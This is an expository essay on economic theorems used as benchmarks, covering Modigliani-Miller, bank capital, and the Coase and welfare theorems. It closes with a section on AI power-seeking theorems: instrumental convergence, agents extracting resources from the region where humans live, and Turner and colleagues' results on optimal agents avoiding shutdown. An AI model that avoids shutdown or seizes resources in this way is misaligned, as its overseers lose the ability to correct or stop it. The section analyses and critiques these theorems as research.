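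But the result depends on the tax schedule. In 1986 Congress cut the top personal rate to 28 percent and the corporate rate to 34 percent. At those rates, a dollar of debt adds 8 cents to a company's value even if shareholders pay no personal tax, and 34 cents if they also pay 28 percent, so the gain remains in every bracket. Miller had allowed for such a case in 1977. Modigliani never accepted Miller's argument, and told Gifford in 1998 that Miller was wrong to think taxes made no difference.

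### What managers know and investors don't

In all these theories, investors can value a company correctly. Myers and Nicholas Majluf (1984) dropped that assumption. Suppose a company's existing assets are worth either 150 or 50, with equal chances, and only its managers know which. It can invest 100 in a project worth 110, but has to raise the 100 by selling shares. Investors who can't tell the two cases apart expect the company to be worth 210 after the investment, so they ask for 100/210 of it. If the existing assets are really worth 150, the company will be worth 260, and the old shareholders' part will be worth about 136. Without the project they would have 150, so managers who act in their interest turn down a profitable project.

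Investors can work this out too, so they conclude that a company selling shares probably has the poorer assets, and its share price falls when it announces the sale. If the company could borrow safely, it would owe 100 whichever assets it had, and the old shareholders would keep the rest. Myers and Majluf therefore expected companies to spend their own cash first, then borrow, and sell shares only as a last resort. Modigliani and Miller had seen part of this in 1963, when they supposed that companies keep some borrowing power in reserve so that they never have to sell shares too cheaply.

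Debt can also carry information. *The Modigliani-Miller Theorem at 60* (2018), a legal essay, describes Stephen Ross's 1977 argument that managers borrow more to show that they expect good results. Investors believe the signal because sending it is costly.

Economists now had a long list of reasons why debt matters, but they did not agree on how important each one was. In 1989 Michael Pinegar asked the finance chiefs of the Fortune 500 companies what influenced their decisions. Tax deductions and bankruptcy costs, the two sides of the trade-off theory, "did not come up big", he told Gifford. The executives cared more about the risk and expected return of whatever they were financing.

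### Miller looks back

The 2018 essay calls this approach the "reverse" theorem and turns the original theorem's hypotheses into a checklist for lawyers: financing can matter only through information, transaction costs, taxes and other regulation, or non-cash benefits. For example, airlines often lease their aircraft. The owner of a new plane can deduct its depreciation from taxable profits, but many airlines earn too little to use the deduction, so it is worth more to a leasing company. The checklist includes taxes as a possible reason, but finding this explanation required knowledge of the tax code.

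Miller gave a similar account in his 1988 retrospective, writing that "nothing matters" was far from anything he and Modigliani had said about practice, though he admitted that their provocative style may have encouraged the idea. He wished they had stressed that "showing what doesn't matter can also show, by implication, what does". Douglas Diamond, writing in the Chicago Booth Review (2015), reads the dividend theorem similarly, as the first analysis of the subject rather than a final answer on what companies should pay.

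The record supports Miller only in part. He never said that nothing matters, and in their 1958 article he and Modigliani warned against that reading and invited others to relax their "drastic simplifications". But he did believe that leverage matters less than most people thought. He and Modigliani assumed that the theorem was a good approximation for real markets, which would mean that debt has little effect on the value of a typical company, whatever reasons a treasurer has for preferring one kind of financing. In 1977 Miller went further and argued that value would be independent of debt even with corporate taxes. As late as 1998 he told Gifford that forty years of experience had shown "not much easy systematic gain from leverage, other than taxes".

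### Glendale Federal's lost leverage

Miller defended that belief in court in December 1997. Glendale Federal, a Californian savings bank, had taken over First Federal of Broward County in Florida in 1981, when Broward's liabilities exceeded its assets by $734 million. The government let Glendale treat this gap as an asset, "supervisory goodwill", and count it towards the capital (roughly, equity) that regulators require. Glendale was to write the goodwill off over 40 years, but Congress ended the arrangement in 1989, and the Supreme Court later held that the government had broken a contract.

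Capital rules limit how much a bank can lend for each dollar of capital, so Glendale had to raise money or shrink. The Department of Justice's Supreme Court petition, *United States v. Glendale*, reports that Glendale cut its assets from $25.6 billion to $14.4 billion and sued for the profits it would have made on the other $11.2 billion. It claimed a return of at least 1.1 percent, which is about $123 million a year.

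Miller testified for the government that Glendale had lost nothing of value, because leverage has no value by itself. If a bank borrows at a fair rate and lends at a fair rate, it earns only the going reward for the risk. Citron (2001), in *The Continuing Cost of the S&L Crisis*, recalls that Miller also told a joke about a boy who digs through manure because he is sure there is a pony in it.

In *Glendale Federal Bank, FSB v. The United States* (1999), Chief Judge Loren Smith called Miller "a brilliant scholar" but found his testimony "of little utility in this case". Savings banks can borrow more cheaply than other companies because the government insures their deposits. Their profits also depend on their managers, branches and local markets. The theorem's assumption that everyone borrows on the same terms therefore failed. If insured depositors accept 4 percent where uninsured lenders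 would want 4.5, each extra billion dollars of deposits saves the bank $5 million a year, less the insurance premium. Leverage then has value, and a rule that takes it away harms the shareholders.

Smith also rejected the government's argument that a company with profitable opportunities can always raise capital. Investment bankers testified that investors would not put money into savings banks in the years after 1989, and he believed them over the theory. But on another of Glendale's claims, he reasoned much as Miller would have. The bank had raised $451 million from investors in 1993 and claimed that this had cost it $1.207 billion. Smith found this implausible because, by elementary principles of finance, raising $451 million had cost Glendale $451 million.

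Glendale did not win its lost profits either. Smith was sure they were substantial, but he found the bank's model too speculative, and its executives had contradicted their own earlier affidavits. He awarded $909 million on other grounds. In 2001 an appeals court reversed most of this award, leaving $381 million. Its reasons concerned what the government had gained from the merger, not the value of leverage.

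Citron, who had worked on the government's case, defended Miller's economics by writing that more loans don't always mean more profits, a point for which Miller had "won the Nobel Prize, in part". Loans can lose money, but this defence misstated the theorem Miller had proved with Modigliani, which is about how a company pays for its assets and takes the earnings of those assets as given.

In a related case, judges struggled to determine what equity costs. LaSalle Talman, another savings bank, received $300 million from its new owner to replace its lost goodwill, and asked the government to reimburse the dividends it paid in return. The trial judge refused because no law obliged the bank to pay dividends. According to the Court of Federal Claims (2005), the appeals court reversed him and told him to count the dividends minus whatever the bank had gained by holding cash instead of goodwill.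 Without that subtraction, the government would be paying for money that the bank still had and could lend.

### Is bank equity expensive?

After the 2008 financial crisis, whether banks differ from other companies became a question of public policy. McGraw Hill's *Does MM Apply to Banks?* puts the debt of healthy industrial companies at around 35 percent. Just before the crisis, Barclays, UBS and Deutsche Bank had debts of about 97 to 98 percent of their assets, so a 2 or 3 percent fall in the value of those assets would wipe out their equity.

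Regulators wanted banks to use more equity. Many bankers answered that equity is expensive and that borrowers would pay for it. Suppose a bank's assets must return 5 percent to compensate investors for their risk, and its debt costs 4 percent. Under Proposition II, if equity is 5 percent of assets, debt is 19 times equity and shareholders require a return of 5 + 19 × 1 = 24 percent. If equity is 10 percent of assets, debt is 9 times equity and shareholders require 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 percent.

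| Equity per $100 of assets | Return shareholders require | Cost of equity | Cost of debt | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 24% | $1.20 | $3.80 | $5.00 |
| $10 | 14% | $1.40 | $3.60 | $5.00 |
| $10, required return wrongly held fixed | 24% | $2.40 | $3.60 | $6.00 |

The extra equity halves the shareholders' risk. When the assets lose 1 percent of their value, the first bank's shareholders lose 20 percent of their money and the second bank's lose 10 percent. Anyone who keeps the 24 percent fixed overlooks this and concludes that the extra equity raises the bank's costs from 5 percent to 6.

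Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, came close to this mistake in a paper on the crisis. Macroresilience's *Modigliani-Miller and Banking* (2010) quotes him as warning that without adequate leverage, returns would not be "high enough to attract capital". The economist Greg Mankiw asked whether this contradicted the theorem. Macroresilience thought that Greenspan's argument did contradict it as stated, but that his conclusion was right because governments protect banks' creditors and so make debt artificially cheap, which Greenspan had not mentioned.

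Anat Admati, Peter DeMarzo, Martin Hellwig and Paul Pfleiderer made the fullest case against the bankers in "Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation", first circulated in 2010. Critics in the earlier disputes had accused enthusiasts of applying a theorem where its hypotheses fail, but these four accused bankers of ignoring the Modigliani–Miller theorem. They did not claim that it holds exactly for banks. They argued that anyone who thinks equity is costly has to name the hypothesis that fails and show that the resulting cost falls on society as well as on the bank. They also attacked the common idea that banks must "set aside" capital and leave it idle, since equity is money that shareholders have put in and a bank can lend it like any other.

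The theorem assumes there are no taxes, which is one of the assumptions that fails. If the bank in the table replaces $5 of debt with equity, it loses a deduction for 20 cents of interest and, at a tax rate of 25 percent, pays 5 cents more in tax. That raises its costs from 5 percent to 5.05 percent, but the treasury receives the 5 cents. Similarly, a bank with more equity benefits less from government guarantees, and taxpayers carry less of its risk. On this view, the extra tax and the smaller benefit from guarantees are costs to the bank but not to the country, unless the subsidy was paying for something useful.

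Miller had reached a similar conclusion in 1995. He thought the propositions applied to banks in principle, and warned that "you cannot hope to lever up a sow's ear into a silk purse". In November 2010 twenty economists, including Myers and Ross, wrote to the *Financial Times* that banks should fund at least 15 percent of their total assets with equity. Myers and Ross were known for identifying reasons why financing matters, but they did not think those reasons justified the leverage that banks had.

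In *Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks* (2013), DeAngelo and Stulz replied that a bank's debt is one of its products as well as a source of funds, which this case overlooks. People accept a low return on deposits because they can spend or withdraw the money at any time. In their model, high leverage is best even without taxes, guarantees or conflicts of interest, because people will pay a premium for such liquid claims. They also warned that banks under strict leverage limits would lose business to lenders the limits don't cover.

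This is a later version of the "super premium" for safety that Durand described in 1952. Modigliani and Miller replied to Durand that other people could supply safe debt as well. That reply is weaker here, because few individuals can create something as convenient as a current account.

The argument depends on the size of the premium and on whether equity displaces deposits. If depositors give up 0.3 percentage points of interest for convenience, replacing $5 of deposits costs the bank 1.5 cents per $100 of assets. A bank can also add equity without giving up any deposits. For example, a bank with $95 of deposits and $5 of equity can sell $5.56 of new shares and buy bonds with the proceeds, which raises equity to 10 percent of its assets and leaves its deposits at $95. Admati and Hellwig added that more equity makes deposits safer, which should make them more useful as money. DeAngelo and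 Stulz largely avoid that point by assuming that a bank can make its assets almost riskless, which banks clearly had not done in 2008.

### How much of the offset occurs

Economists have tried to measure how far shareholders' required return falls when a bank has more equity. In the example, a fall from 24 percent to 14 would be a complete offset, leaving the bank's total cost at 5 percent. In "Optimal Bank Capital" (2013), David Miles, Jing Yang and Gilberto Marcheggiano studied large British banks, and their main estimate was an offset of about 45 percent. With that offset, the required return would fall to 19.5 percent and the total cost would rise to 5.55 percent. William Cline of the Peterson Institute found in 2015 that less than half of the full offset occurred at large American banks.

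Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler reported the same year that American banks with more equity had less risky shares, as the theorem predicts, but that over forty years those shares had not earned lower returns. If that pattern persists, shareholders don't require lower returns for bearing less risk, and extra equity costs a bank nearly as much as bankers say. But past returns are a noisy guide to the returns investors require, and low-risk shares have done surprisingly well in many industries.

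If half of the offset is missing, the theorem is not a good approximation for banks. The bankers' calculation is also wrong, since it gives an increase of a full percentage point, almost twice the estimate of 0.55. Part of the 0.55 is tax and lost subsidy. To decide how much capital banks should have, a regulator has to weigh the rest against the cost of banking crises. Miles and his colleagues did this and concluded that banks should have much more equity than the new international rules required.

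Those rules, known as Basel III, date from 2010. They require common equity of 7 percent of assets, including a buffer, but count safer assets at less than their full value. A separate minimum counts all assets at full value and is set at 3 percent, a fifth of what the twenty economists wanted. In July 2023 American regulators proposed to raise the largest banks' requirements by about 16 percent. The banks campaigned against the plan, and the regulators retreated.

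By 2026 regulators were moving towards lower capital requirements for banks. In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its capital benchmark for British banks from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. US regulators relaxed the unweighted capital requirement for the largest banks from April 2026, partly because they thought it discouraged banks from trading government bonds. The Swiss government, however, responded to the collapse of Credit Suisse by proposing that UBS hold about $26 billion more capital, which UBS opposed.

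The bankers' arithmetic may help to explain that last problem. Suppose Treasury bonds yield 4.1 percent, debt costs 4 percent, and the rule requires $5 of equity for every $100 of bonds. A bank that wants a 14 percent return on all its equity calculates a funding cost of 4.5 percent and doesn't buy the bonds. By Proposition II, shareholders should accept 6 percent on equity that backs such safe assets, which would lower the funding cost to 4.1 percent, equal to the yield. But if enough banks apply the same target return to all their assets, the rule will reduce their trading in Treasuries, whether or not the target makes sense.

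## What economists mean when they call a theorem a benchmark

Both sides of the dispute over bank equity started from the Modigliani–Miller theorem and argued about how far real banks depart from it. Miller had recommended this use of the theorem in 1988, and many economists now describe the Coase theorem and the welfare theorems in the same way. But economists have disagreed since the 1950s about what anyone can learn about a real economy from an imaginary one, and calling a theorem a benchmark does not settle that disagreement.

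### Predictions and assumptions

In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts, not by how realistic its assumptions are. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather, although the air pressure is 15 pounds per square inch in both cases. Friedman concluded that the only way to tell whether 15 is close enough to zero is to see how well the formula works. He thought firms behave as if they had calculated the most profitable course, just as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the relevant mathematics, because firms that stray too far from that course go out of business.

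On this view, the fact that individuals pay more than companies to borrow counts against the Modigliani–Miller theorem only if it makes the theorem's predictions wrong. Modigliani and Miller tested those predictions with their comparison of utilities and oil companies.

Friedman's essay is less clear than its reputation suggests. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki calls it an "F-Mix" of ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Hal Varian noticed that Friedman also wanted assumptions to be "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", which is close to their own view.

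According to Gibbard and Varian's *Economic Models* (1978), an economist who uses a model as an approximation makes two claims: that its conclusions are roughly true, and that they are roughly true because its assumptions are. Without the second claim, there is no reason to expect the model to keep working in new conditions, and economists often want to predict the effects of untried policies. In Shasta County, for example, Ellickson found that the law often made no difference to how neighbours dealt with stray cattle, as the Coase theorem predicts, but the reason was local custom. If newcomers who didn't share the custom bought the ranches, the prediction could fail even though bargaining had become no harder.

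Gibbard and Varian state the second claim much as a mathematician defines a limit. An economist first decides how much error in the conclusion is acceptable, then claims that some degree of accuracy in the assumptions would always keep the error acceptable, and that the assumptions are at least that accurate in the real case. Economists can test this by checking the conclusions, checking the assumptions, or building a second model with more realistic assumptions to see whether the answer changes much. It also helps to know whether the errors all go in one direction. If some firms charge slightly too much and others slightly too little, the errors may cancel out on average, but they may not if other businesses find a way to profit from them.

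Gibbard and Varian distinguish approximations from caricatures, which deliberately exaggerate a few features of an economy. They also mention ideal models, which describe a case that is interesting in its own right or "by comparison to reality". A benchmark is an ideal model in this sense. Gibbard and Varian say little about ideal models because their subject is models meant to describe actual economies. The same theorem can be used as an approximation and as an ideal model. Modigliani and Miller offered theirs as an approximation in 1958, and thirty years later Miller stressed its value as an ideal case.

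### Used cars and coins on a board

The economist Robert Sugden complained that Gibbard and Varian had "disappointingly little to say" about how such models explain anything real (quoted by FutureLearn). In *Credible Worlds* (2000), he looked for an answer in two well-known models.

The first is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the market for used cars. Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between zero and $10,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of $8,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on sale is then worth $4,000 to its owner and $6,000 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $8,000. If the price falls to $6,000, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average car left is worth only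 $4,500 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on sale is worth less than the price to a buyer, so no cars change hands, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

In the second model, which Thomas Schelling published in 1978, the reader scatters two kinds of coin over a board of 64 squares, leaving some squares empty. The reader then moves any coin with too few neighbours of its own kind, say less than a third, to the nearest empty square where it has enough. Sugden ran this on a computer and confirmed Schelling's result that the two kinds usually end up sharply separated. Schelling used the model to suggest that neighbourhoods could become segregated even if most people would accept mixed ones.

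Neither author tested a hypothesis. Akerlof gave no evidence that people who sell nearly new cars know more about them than buyers do. He listed markets that resemble his model, such as insurance, and described guarantees and brand names as ways to keep other markets from resembling it. Sugden remarks that a follower of the philosopher Karl Popper would see signs of pseudo-science here, because Akerlof counts both kinds of market as support for his model.

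Readers may suspect that a benchmark can be made to fit any outcome. If two neighbours reach an efficient bargain, an economist can say the Coase theorem explains it, and if they don't, the economist can look for a transaction cost to explain the failure.

Sugden still defends both models. He thinks they describe worlds the economist has invented, not simplified versions of ours. Any conclusion about the real world is an inductive inference, and we can have more confidence in it if the invented world is a credible account of what could have been true.

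Credibility is a rather weak guide, though. Coase's rancher and farmer are believable, yet Ellickson's real ranchers behaved differently. And if a benchmark had to be credible, Medema's version of the Coase theorem would not qualify, because it assumes a world without transaction costs in which everyone knows everything about everyone else.

### Choosing a model and changing its colour

In *Economics Rules* (2015), Dani Rodrik argued that economics has many models, each suited to some settings, and that the skill lies in choosing among them. He advised economists to check a model's critical assumptions, meaning those that would change the answer if made more realistic.

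Which assumptions are critical depends on the question. Suppose buyers will take Q units at a price of 100 − Q, and making the Qth unit costs Q. Competing firms sell 50 units at a price of 50, while a monopolist sells about 33 at about 67. A tax of 10 per unit raises the price in both cases, by 5 under competition and by about 3 under monopoly. But a price ceiling of 40 reduces the output of competing firms from 50 to 40 and increases the monopolist's from about 33 to 40. An economist can therefore assume competition without much risk when predicting whether a tax will raise the price, but could wrongly predict that a ceiling will reduce output if the seller is in fact a monopolist.

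Paul Pfleiderer, one of the four economists who made the case for more bank equity, worried about people who skip this check. In *Chameleons* (2020, first circulated in 2014), he uses "chameleon" to mean a model whose assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but whose conclusions people apply to it uncritically. A chameleon often starts as what he calls a "bookshelf model". In a passage quoted by Foss (2014) in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, Pfleiderer describes its assumptions as just realistic enough that readers don't reject them immediately. Somebody then draws policy advice from the model. When a critic questions the assumptions, the model's defender replies that it is only a theoretical exercise, but does not withdraw the advice.

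One of Pfleiderer's examples was DeAngelo and Stulz's *Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks*. The title sounds like a statement about actual banks, but the model lets a bank make its assets almost riskless. Pfleiderer had taken the other side in that dispute, but the manoeuvre he describes is a fault whoever is right about banks. He partly blames the idea that economists should not judge models by their assumptions. He also rejects the view that all models deserve equal standing until there is a definitive test. Such tests are rare in economics, so this would protect almost any model.

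A change of interpretation is not always an evasion. Gilboa and Postlewaite, in *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, discuss theories whose interpretation shifts with context. The change becomes an evasion when someone defends the modest interpretation but keeps the conclusions of the ambitious one. The word "benchmark" makes this easy. An economist could advise a government to let polluters and their victims bargain, then answer a question about transaction costs by saying that the Coase theorem is only a benchmark, without changing the advice.

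### Medema's three reasons

Medema concludes that the Coase theorem is a benchmark "and nothing more than this". He argues that it is not a prediction, because theorems are not empirical propositions. Nor does he consider it a policy tool, because no real situation satisfies its assumptions and its conclusion can fail when any of them is loosened. He still finds it useful, for three overlapping reasons.

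One benefit is that the theorem helps people notice possibilities they had missed, such as a market in radio frequencies. Similarly, William Fischel realized in 1978 that zoning rules work like a property right held by the community. If bargaining cost nothing, land would therefore go to its most valuable use whether the community or the landowner held the right.

Medema's second reason is that economists can loosen the assumptions one at a time and study what happens. Suppose a factory gains 100 − q dollars by emitting its qth ton of smoke, and that ton does q dollars of damage to the neighbours. The efficient amount is 50 tons. If a contract costs a fixed $450, the two sides will still agree on 50 tons whoever holds the right, because moving there is worth $2,500. If the contract instead costs $10 for each ton by which it changes emissions, the result depends on who holds the right. If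 the factory has the right to smoke, it starts at 100 tons and the neighbours pay it to cut only to 55. If the neighbours have the right to clean air, they sell permission for only 45. Medema uses this difference between fixed and variable costs to argue against versions of the theorem that require only low transaction costs. He also regards the many supposed disproofs of the theorem as applications of the benchmark, since each shows what happens without one of the assumptions.

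The third reason is that comparing the real world with the ideal can suggest better institutions. For instance, several towns may need a landfill, and one may have the best site. Officials from the other towns can negotiate compensation with that town's officials. But if the decision goes to a local vote, nobody can bargain with each voter separately, so the voters will probably refuse. This is an argument for leaving such decisions to officials, although it assumes the officials represent the people who will live beside the landfill.

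A benchmark can also be a poor guide to what usually happens. Daron Acemoglu considered whether political bargaining leads to efficient policies, as a political version of the Coase theorem implies. The main obstacle is that people in power can't make binding promises about what they will do later. Acemoglu allowed that the theorem might be a "useful benchmark" but thought a model of conflict explained politics better.

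### Blaug's objection

Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green admit that governments can rarely make lump-sum transfers, but still call the second welfare theorem "a very useful reference point". Blaug replied that something "so patently impractical" could not be a useful reference point. He then extended his complaint to the Coase theorem, which he considered the first welfare theorem in disguise. Medema cites the remark about impracticality as an objection to treating the Coase theorem as a benchmark, but Blaug made it about the second welfare theorem.

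Blaug called the profession's attitude schizophrenic because textbook writers label these theorems fundamental, spend many pages proving them, and then tell students that they don't apply to the real world. He complained that Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green never explain, in almost 1,000 pages, how an economist could check whether people really are price-takers in complete markets. He suspected that the theorems survive because they make an ideological belief in markets look scientific. As evidence, he noted that conservatives tend to think real markets are close to the ideal, while liberals and radicals deny it. If so, politics probably influences both groups, but we can't infer from this which group is right.

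The example of the feather in a vacuum answers Blaug's question as he put it. Nobody lives in a vacuum, but physicists can use one as a reference point because they know how to calculate drag. His complaint about the textbook is harder to answer, because a reference point is not much use to someone who has never learned to measure how far real cases depart from it.

Blaug wanted economists to contribute facts instead. In a debate about charging drivers to use busy roads, they could report who drives, what those people earn and how much less they would drive at a higher price. The case for charging them is that drivers delay one another without paying for it. This is an externality, and so a departure from the first theorem's hypotheses. Economists can evidently study such a departure without the theorem, so the example doesn't show that Blaug needed it. Pigou proposed taxing traffic on a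 congested road in 1920, decades before anyone proved the theorem in its general form.

### Do economists treat the first theorem as policy advice?

Medema supports his view of the Coase theorem by comparing it with the first welfare theorem, which he says "is not treated by economists as" an empirical proposition or a policy tool. But Blaug quotes a 2004 textbook in which Richard Just, David Hueth and Andrew Schmitz write that economists who regard markets as competitive and oppose government intervention make wide use of the theorem. They name Friedman and the Chicago school as the best-known examples. Fisher, too, wrote that the welfare theorems underlie looser statements about the desirability of free markets. Starr based his advice against public housing and education on the second theorem, so it is weaker evidence against Medema's claim.

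Medema could reply that these economists add the good-approximation assumption to the theorem, and that only the assumption is empirical. That is logically correct, but his statement was about how economists treat the theorem, and people who cite it against government intervention are using it as a policy tool. In a footnote he says only that economists have "seldom" given the theorem any policy relevance. A few quotations are enough to refute the statement in his main text, but refuting the footnote would require counting how often economists use the theorem in each way.

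### A test for a useful benchmark

A theorem can reasonably be called a good benchmark if people can list the ways a real case departs from its hypotheses, measure each departure, and work out from theory or evidence how it affects the outcome. The falling feather passes this test because people can measure the air's density and calculate its effect with the drag equation.

If economists can't list the departures, they can blame any disappointing result on whichever one they like. They must also be able to measure a departure without looking at the outcome. Otherwise they are like Allen, who counts whatever makes the Coase theorem fail as a transaction cost. The measurements don't help unless economists also know what effects the departures have. In the second-best example, breaking up the monopoly brought the market closer to the theorem's hypotheses but eliminated its whole surplus.

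Medema might find this test too strict, since his first reason requires only that the theorem give people ideas. Coase's argument did lead people to look for bargains where nobody had looked before. But an economist who recommends a policy needs evidence about whether those bargains exist, which the argument alone doesn't provide. The test also makes chameleons easier to recognize, because someone who has measured the departures from the theorem's assumptions can answer a critic's questions about them without retreating to pure theory.

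The Modigliani–Miller theorem works best as a benchmark, at least for taxes. Tax rates are public, and Miller's 1977 formula converts them into a gain or loss per dollar of debt. Warner measured the direct costs of bankruptcy for railroads, and Miles and his colleagues estimated how much of the predicted offset occurs at British banks. Economists know much less about the indirect costs of financial distress or the effects of information that managers don't share. The theorem is therefore more useful for studying a change in tax law than for explaining why a particular company borrows so little.

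For the Coase theorem, the answer varies from case to case. In the smoke example, an investigator could learn from the parties' bills that contracting costs $10 per ton, and calculate that emissions will be 5 tons too high or too low, depending on who holds the right. Private information is harder to observe, but Myerson and Satterthwaite's model at least gives the size of its effect under stated assumptions. The lawyers in Farnsworth's nuisance cases blamed the failure to bargain on bad feeling between the neighbours. Nobody has a good way to measure such feeling before a negotiation fails, or to predict how many bargains it will prevent.

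The first welfare theorem works as a benchmark for a single market that departs from its assumptions in one way. If firms charge 22 for something that costs 20 to make, economists can use Harberger's method to estimate the welfare loss. For a whole economy, Lipsey and Lancaster's result implies that they would need to know the size of every important distortion and how the distortions interact. People who call the theorem a benchmark for a whole economy are therefore promising a comparison they usually can't make.

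The second welfare theorem, which Blaug thought the more hopeless of the two, is a better benchmark than he expected. In the earlier example, Dana can earn $2,000 a week, but she could avoid the $800 transfer to Eli by working 8 hours instead of 40, earning $400 as he does, and claiming the grant meant for him. Suppose she values each free hour at $10, so the extra 32 hours are worth $320 to her. With a $640 transfer, she would have $1,360 if she worked full time. If she claimed the grant, she would have $1,040 plus free time worth $320, which is the same total. With any larger transfer, she would be better off pretending to be a low earner. Because the government doesn't know what she can earn, the largest workable transfer is $160 below the theorem's $800 benchmark. To make the same calculation, a real government would have to estimate how millions of people value their free time.

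## Power-seeking theorems in AI, 2015 to 2026

Like the invisible hand, the idea that most goals make power useful was popular before anyone tried to prove it. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who warned in 2008 that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions "will resist being turned off". A robot can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even if its designers never gave it the goal of surviving. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea into a thesis called instrumental convergence. Survival, resources and better technology would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, so he expected many intelligent agents to pursue them.

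Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that this thesis combines the claim that certain things would help with many goals and the claim that many agents would pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Since 2015, several researchers have tried to strengthen the argument with power-seeking theorems, the earliest of which concerned resources. These theorems state that for most goals in a specified set, the best behaviour keeps options open or avoids shutdown.

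### Taking resources from a region

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published their theorems in 2015. In their model, which Thorstad restates, the universe consists of separate regions. An agent divides its resources among them and tries to maximize the total value it places on their states. Suppose it can extract at least as many resources from one region as it uses there. If it is indifferent to that region and could gain by using the resources elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. If it cares about the region, every optimal plan still does so when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most value it could lose there.

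Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with regions made of bits. An agent can destroy a bit in one region for the energy to switch on a bit in another. If a bit is worth 1 to the agent in the region where humans live and 3 elsewhere, each transfer gains the agent 2, so it keeps destroying bits in the human region as long as there are bits to switch on elsewhere. Thorstad replies that designers could choose different weights. If a bit is worth 3 in the human region and 1 elsewhere, the agent moves resources to the human region instead.

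Benson-Tilsen and Soares also wrote that human preferences are "unlikely to be satisfied" in such a universe, because they are complicated and independent of the agent's preferences. This independence is a further assumption about what the agent wants, which the theorems don't establish.

### The 2021 theorem on shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, did without regions and resources. They posted a first version in 2019, which assumed that rewards were random, and published a more general one at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Their subject is reinforcement learning, in which a reward function gives a score to each state an agent can be in. An optimal policy is the behaviour that scores highest. Their result on shutdown has these hypotheses:

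- A finite, visible world: there are finitely many states and actions, the agent always knows which state it is in, and what happens next depends only on that state and its action, and perhaps on chance.
- Rewards for states: the reward function gives each state a number.
- Optimality: the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited time.
- Shutdown: this is a single state that the agent can never leave.
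- Alternatives: the agent could instead reach at least one other state and stay there for good.

Any reward function's numbers can be rearranged among the states. According to the theorem, at least as many of the possible arrangements make it best to end up somewhere other than shutdown as make shutdown best, with ties counted for neither side. If there are two or more alternatives to shutdown, the first group of arrangements is strictly larger for at least some reward functions.

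For example, suppose a robot at a junction can shut down or go to the garage, the kitchen or the garden, and it stays wherever it goes. The four end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 arrangements. An optimal robot goes to the state worth 4. Shutdown is worth 4 in 6 arrangements, because the other three rewards can be ordered in 3 × 2 × 1 ways. In the other 18, avoiding shutdown is optimal. The reward at the junction doesn't matter, because the robot spends one step there and an unlimited number at its destination.

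Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of goals. Suppose a robot can either shut down or choose among three other states, and the reward for each of the four is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutting down gives an average reward of 1/2, while choosing the best of the other three gives an average of 3/4. In this case, avoiding shutdown gives the robot more power and is also optimal for most goals.

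A move that leads to more power is not always optimal for most goals. In an example from the paper's appendix, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first move is optimal for only a third of random goals because it is a detour for the rest. The title *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is therefore true only in environments with a suitable structure. The paper also has results for agents that care less about later rewards, but those results require symmetries that Turner and colleagues call "hard-to-satisfy".

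### What "most" counts

In this theorem, "most" refers to a count of arrangements. The count gives a probability only if every arrangement is equally likely, which the theorem does not assume. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and later add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Suppose a designer wants the robot to shut down and tries to give that state the highest reward. If this works 90 percent of the time, and the rewards end up in a random order the other 10 percent, the probability that the robot avoids shutdown is 0.1 × 18/24, or 7.5 percent. If the designer instead tries to give the garden the highest reward, the probability is 90 + 7.5 = 97.5 percent. The theorem holds in both cases, so we can't use it to work out how likely the robot is to avoid shutdown.

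Real trained systems depart further from the theorems' assumptions. They rarely behave optimally, they see only part of their surroundings, and training may not give them the goal of maximizing reward. Resisting shutdown is also different from choosing not to shut down. The robot at the junction picks one of four destinations, and nobody is trying to switch it off.

The count also depends on what the goals are about. In a later post, Turner considered goals that can assign a separate value to every complete history of actions and observations. The tendency to avoid shutdown disappears for such goals, because as many histories begin with shutting down as with carrying on. This holds only if the model keeps recording the agent's actions after shutdown, even though they no longer have any effect. Turner also noted that practical reward functions depend on a few features of the world, which rules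 out many arrangements. For example, an agent that loses points for every resource it holds in a strategy game will learn to throw its resources away.

### Agents that are not optimal

In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement that agents act optimally, and also allowed agents that can't see everything and environments with infinitely many options. Their main assumption is that the agent is retargetable, which roughly means that changing the numbers in its goal can redirect its choices from one outcome to another. A robot that always goes to the state with the lowest reward avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 arrangements, just as the optimal robot does. A robot that always shuts down, whatever the numbers in its goal, isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

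This condition is much weaker than optimality, but the theorem is still about the number of arrangements. Clark describes such results as "generic tendencies across goal-space, not facts about any fixed agent".

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to account for training in the argument. They considered all the goals compatible with what an agent learned in training and concluded that an agent with such a goal "is likely to take actions that avoid shutdown in a new situation".

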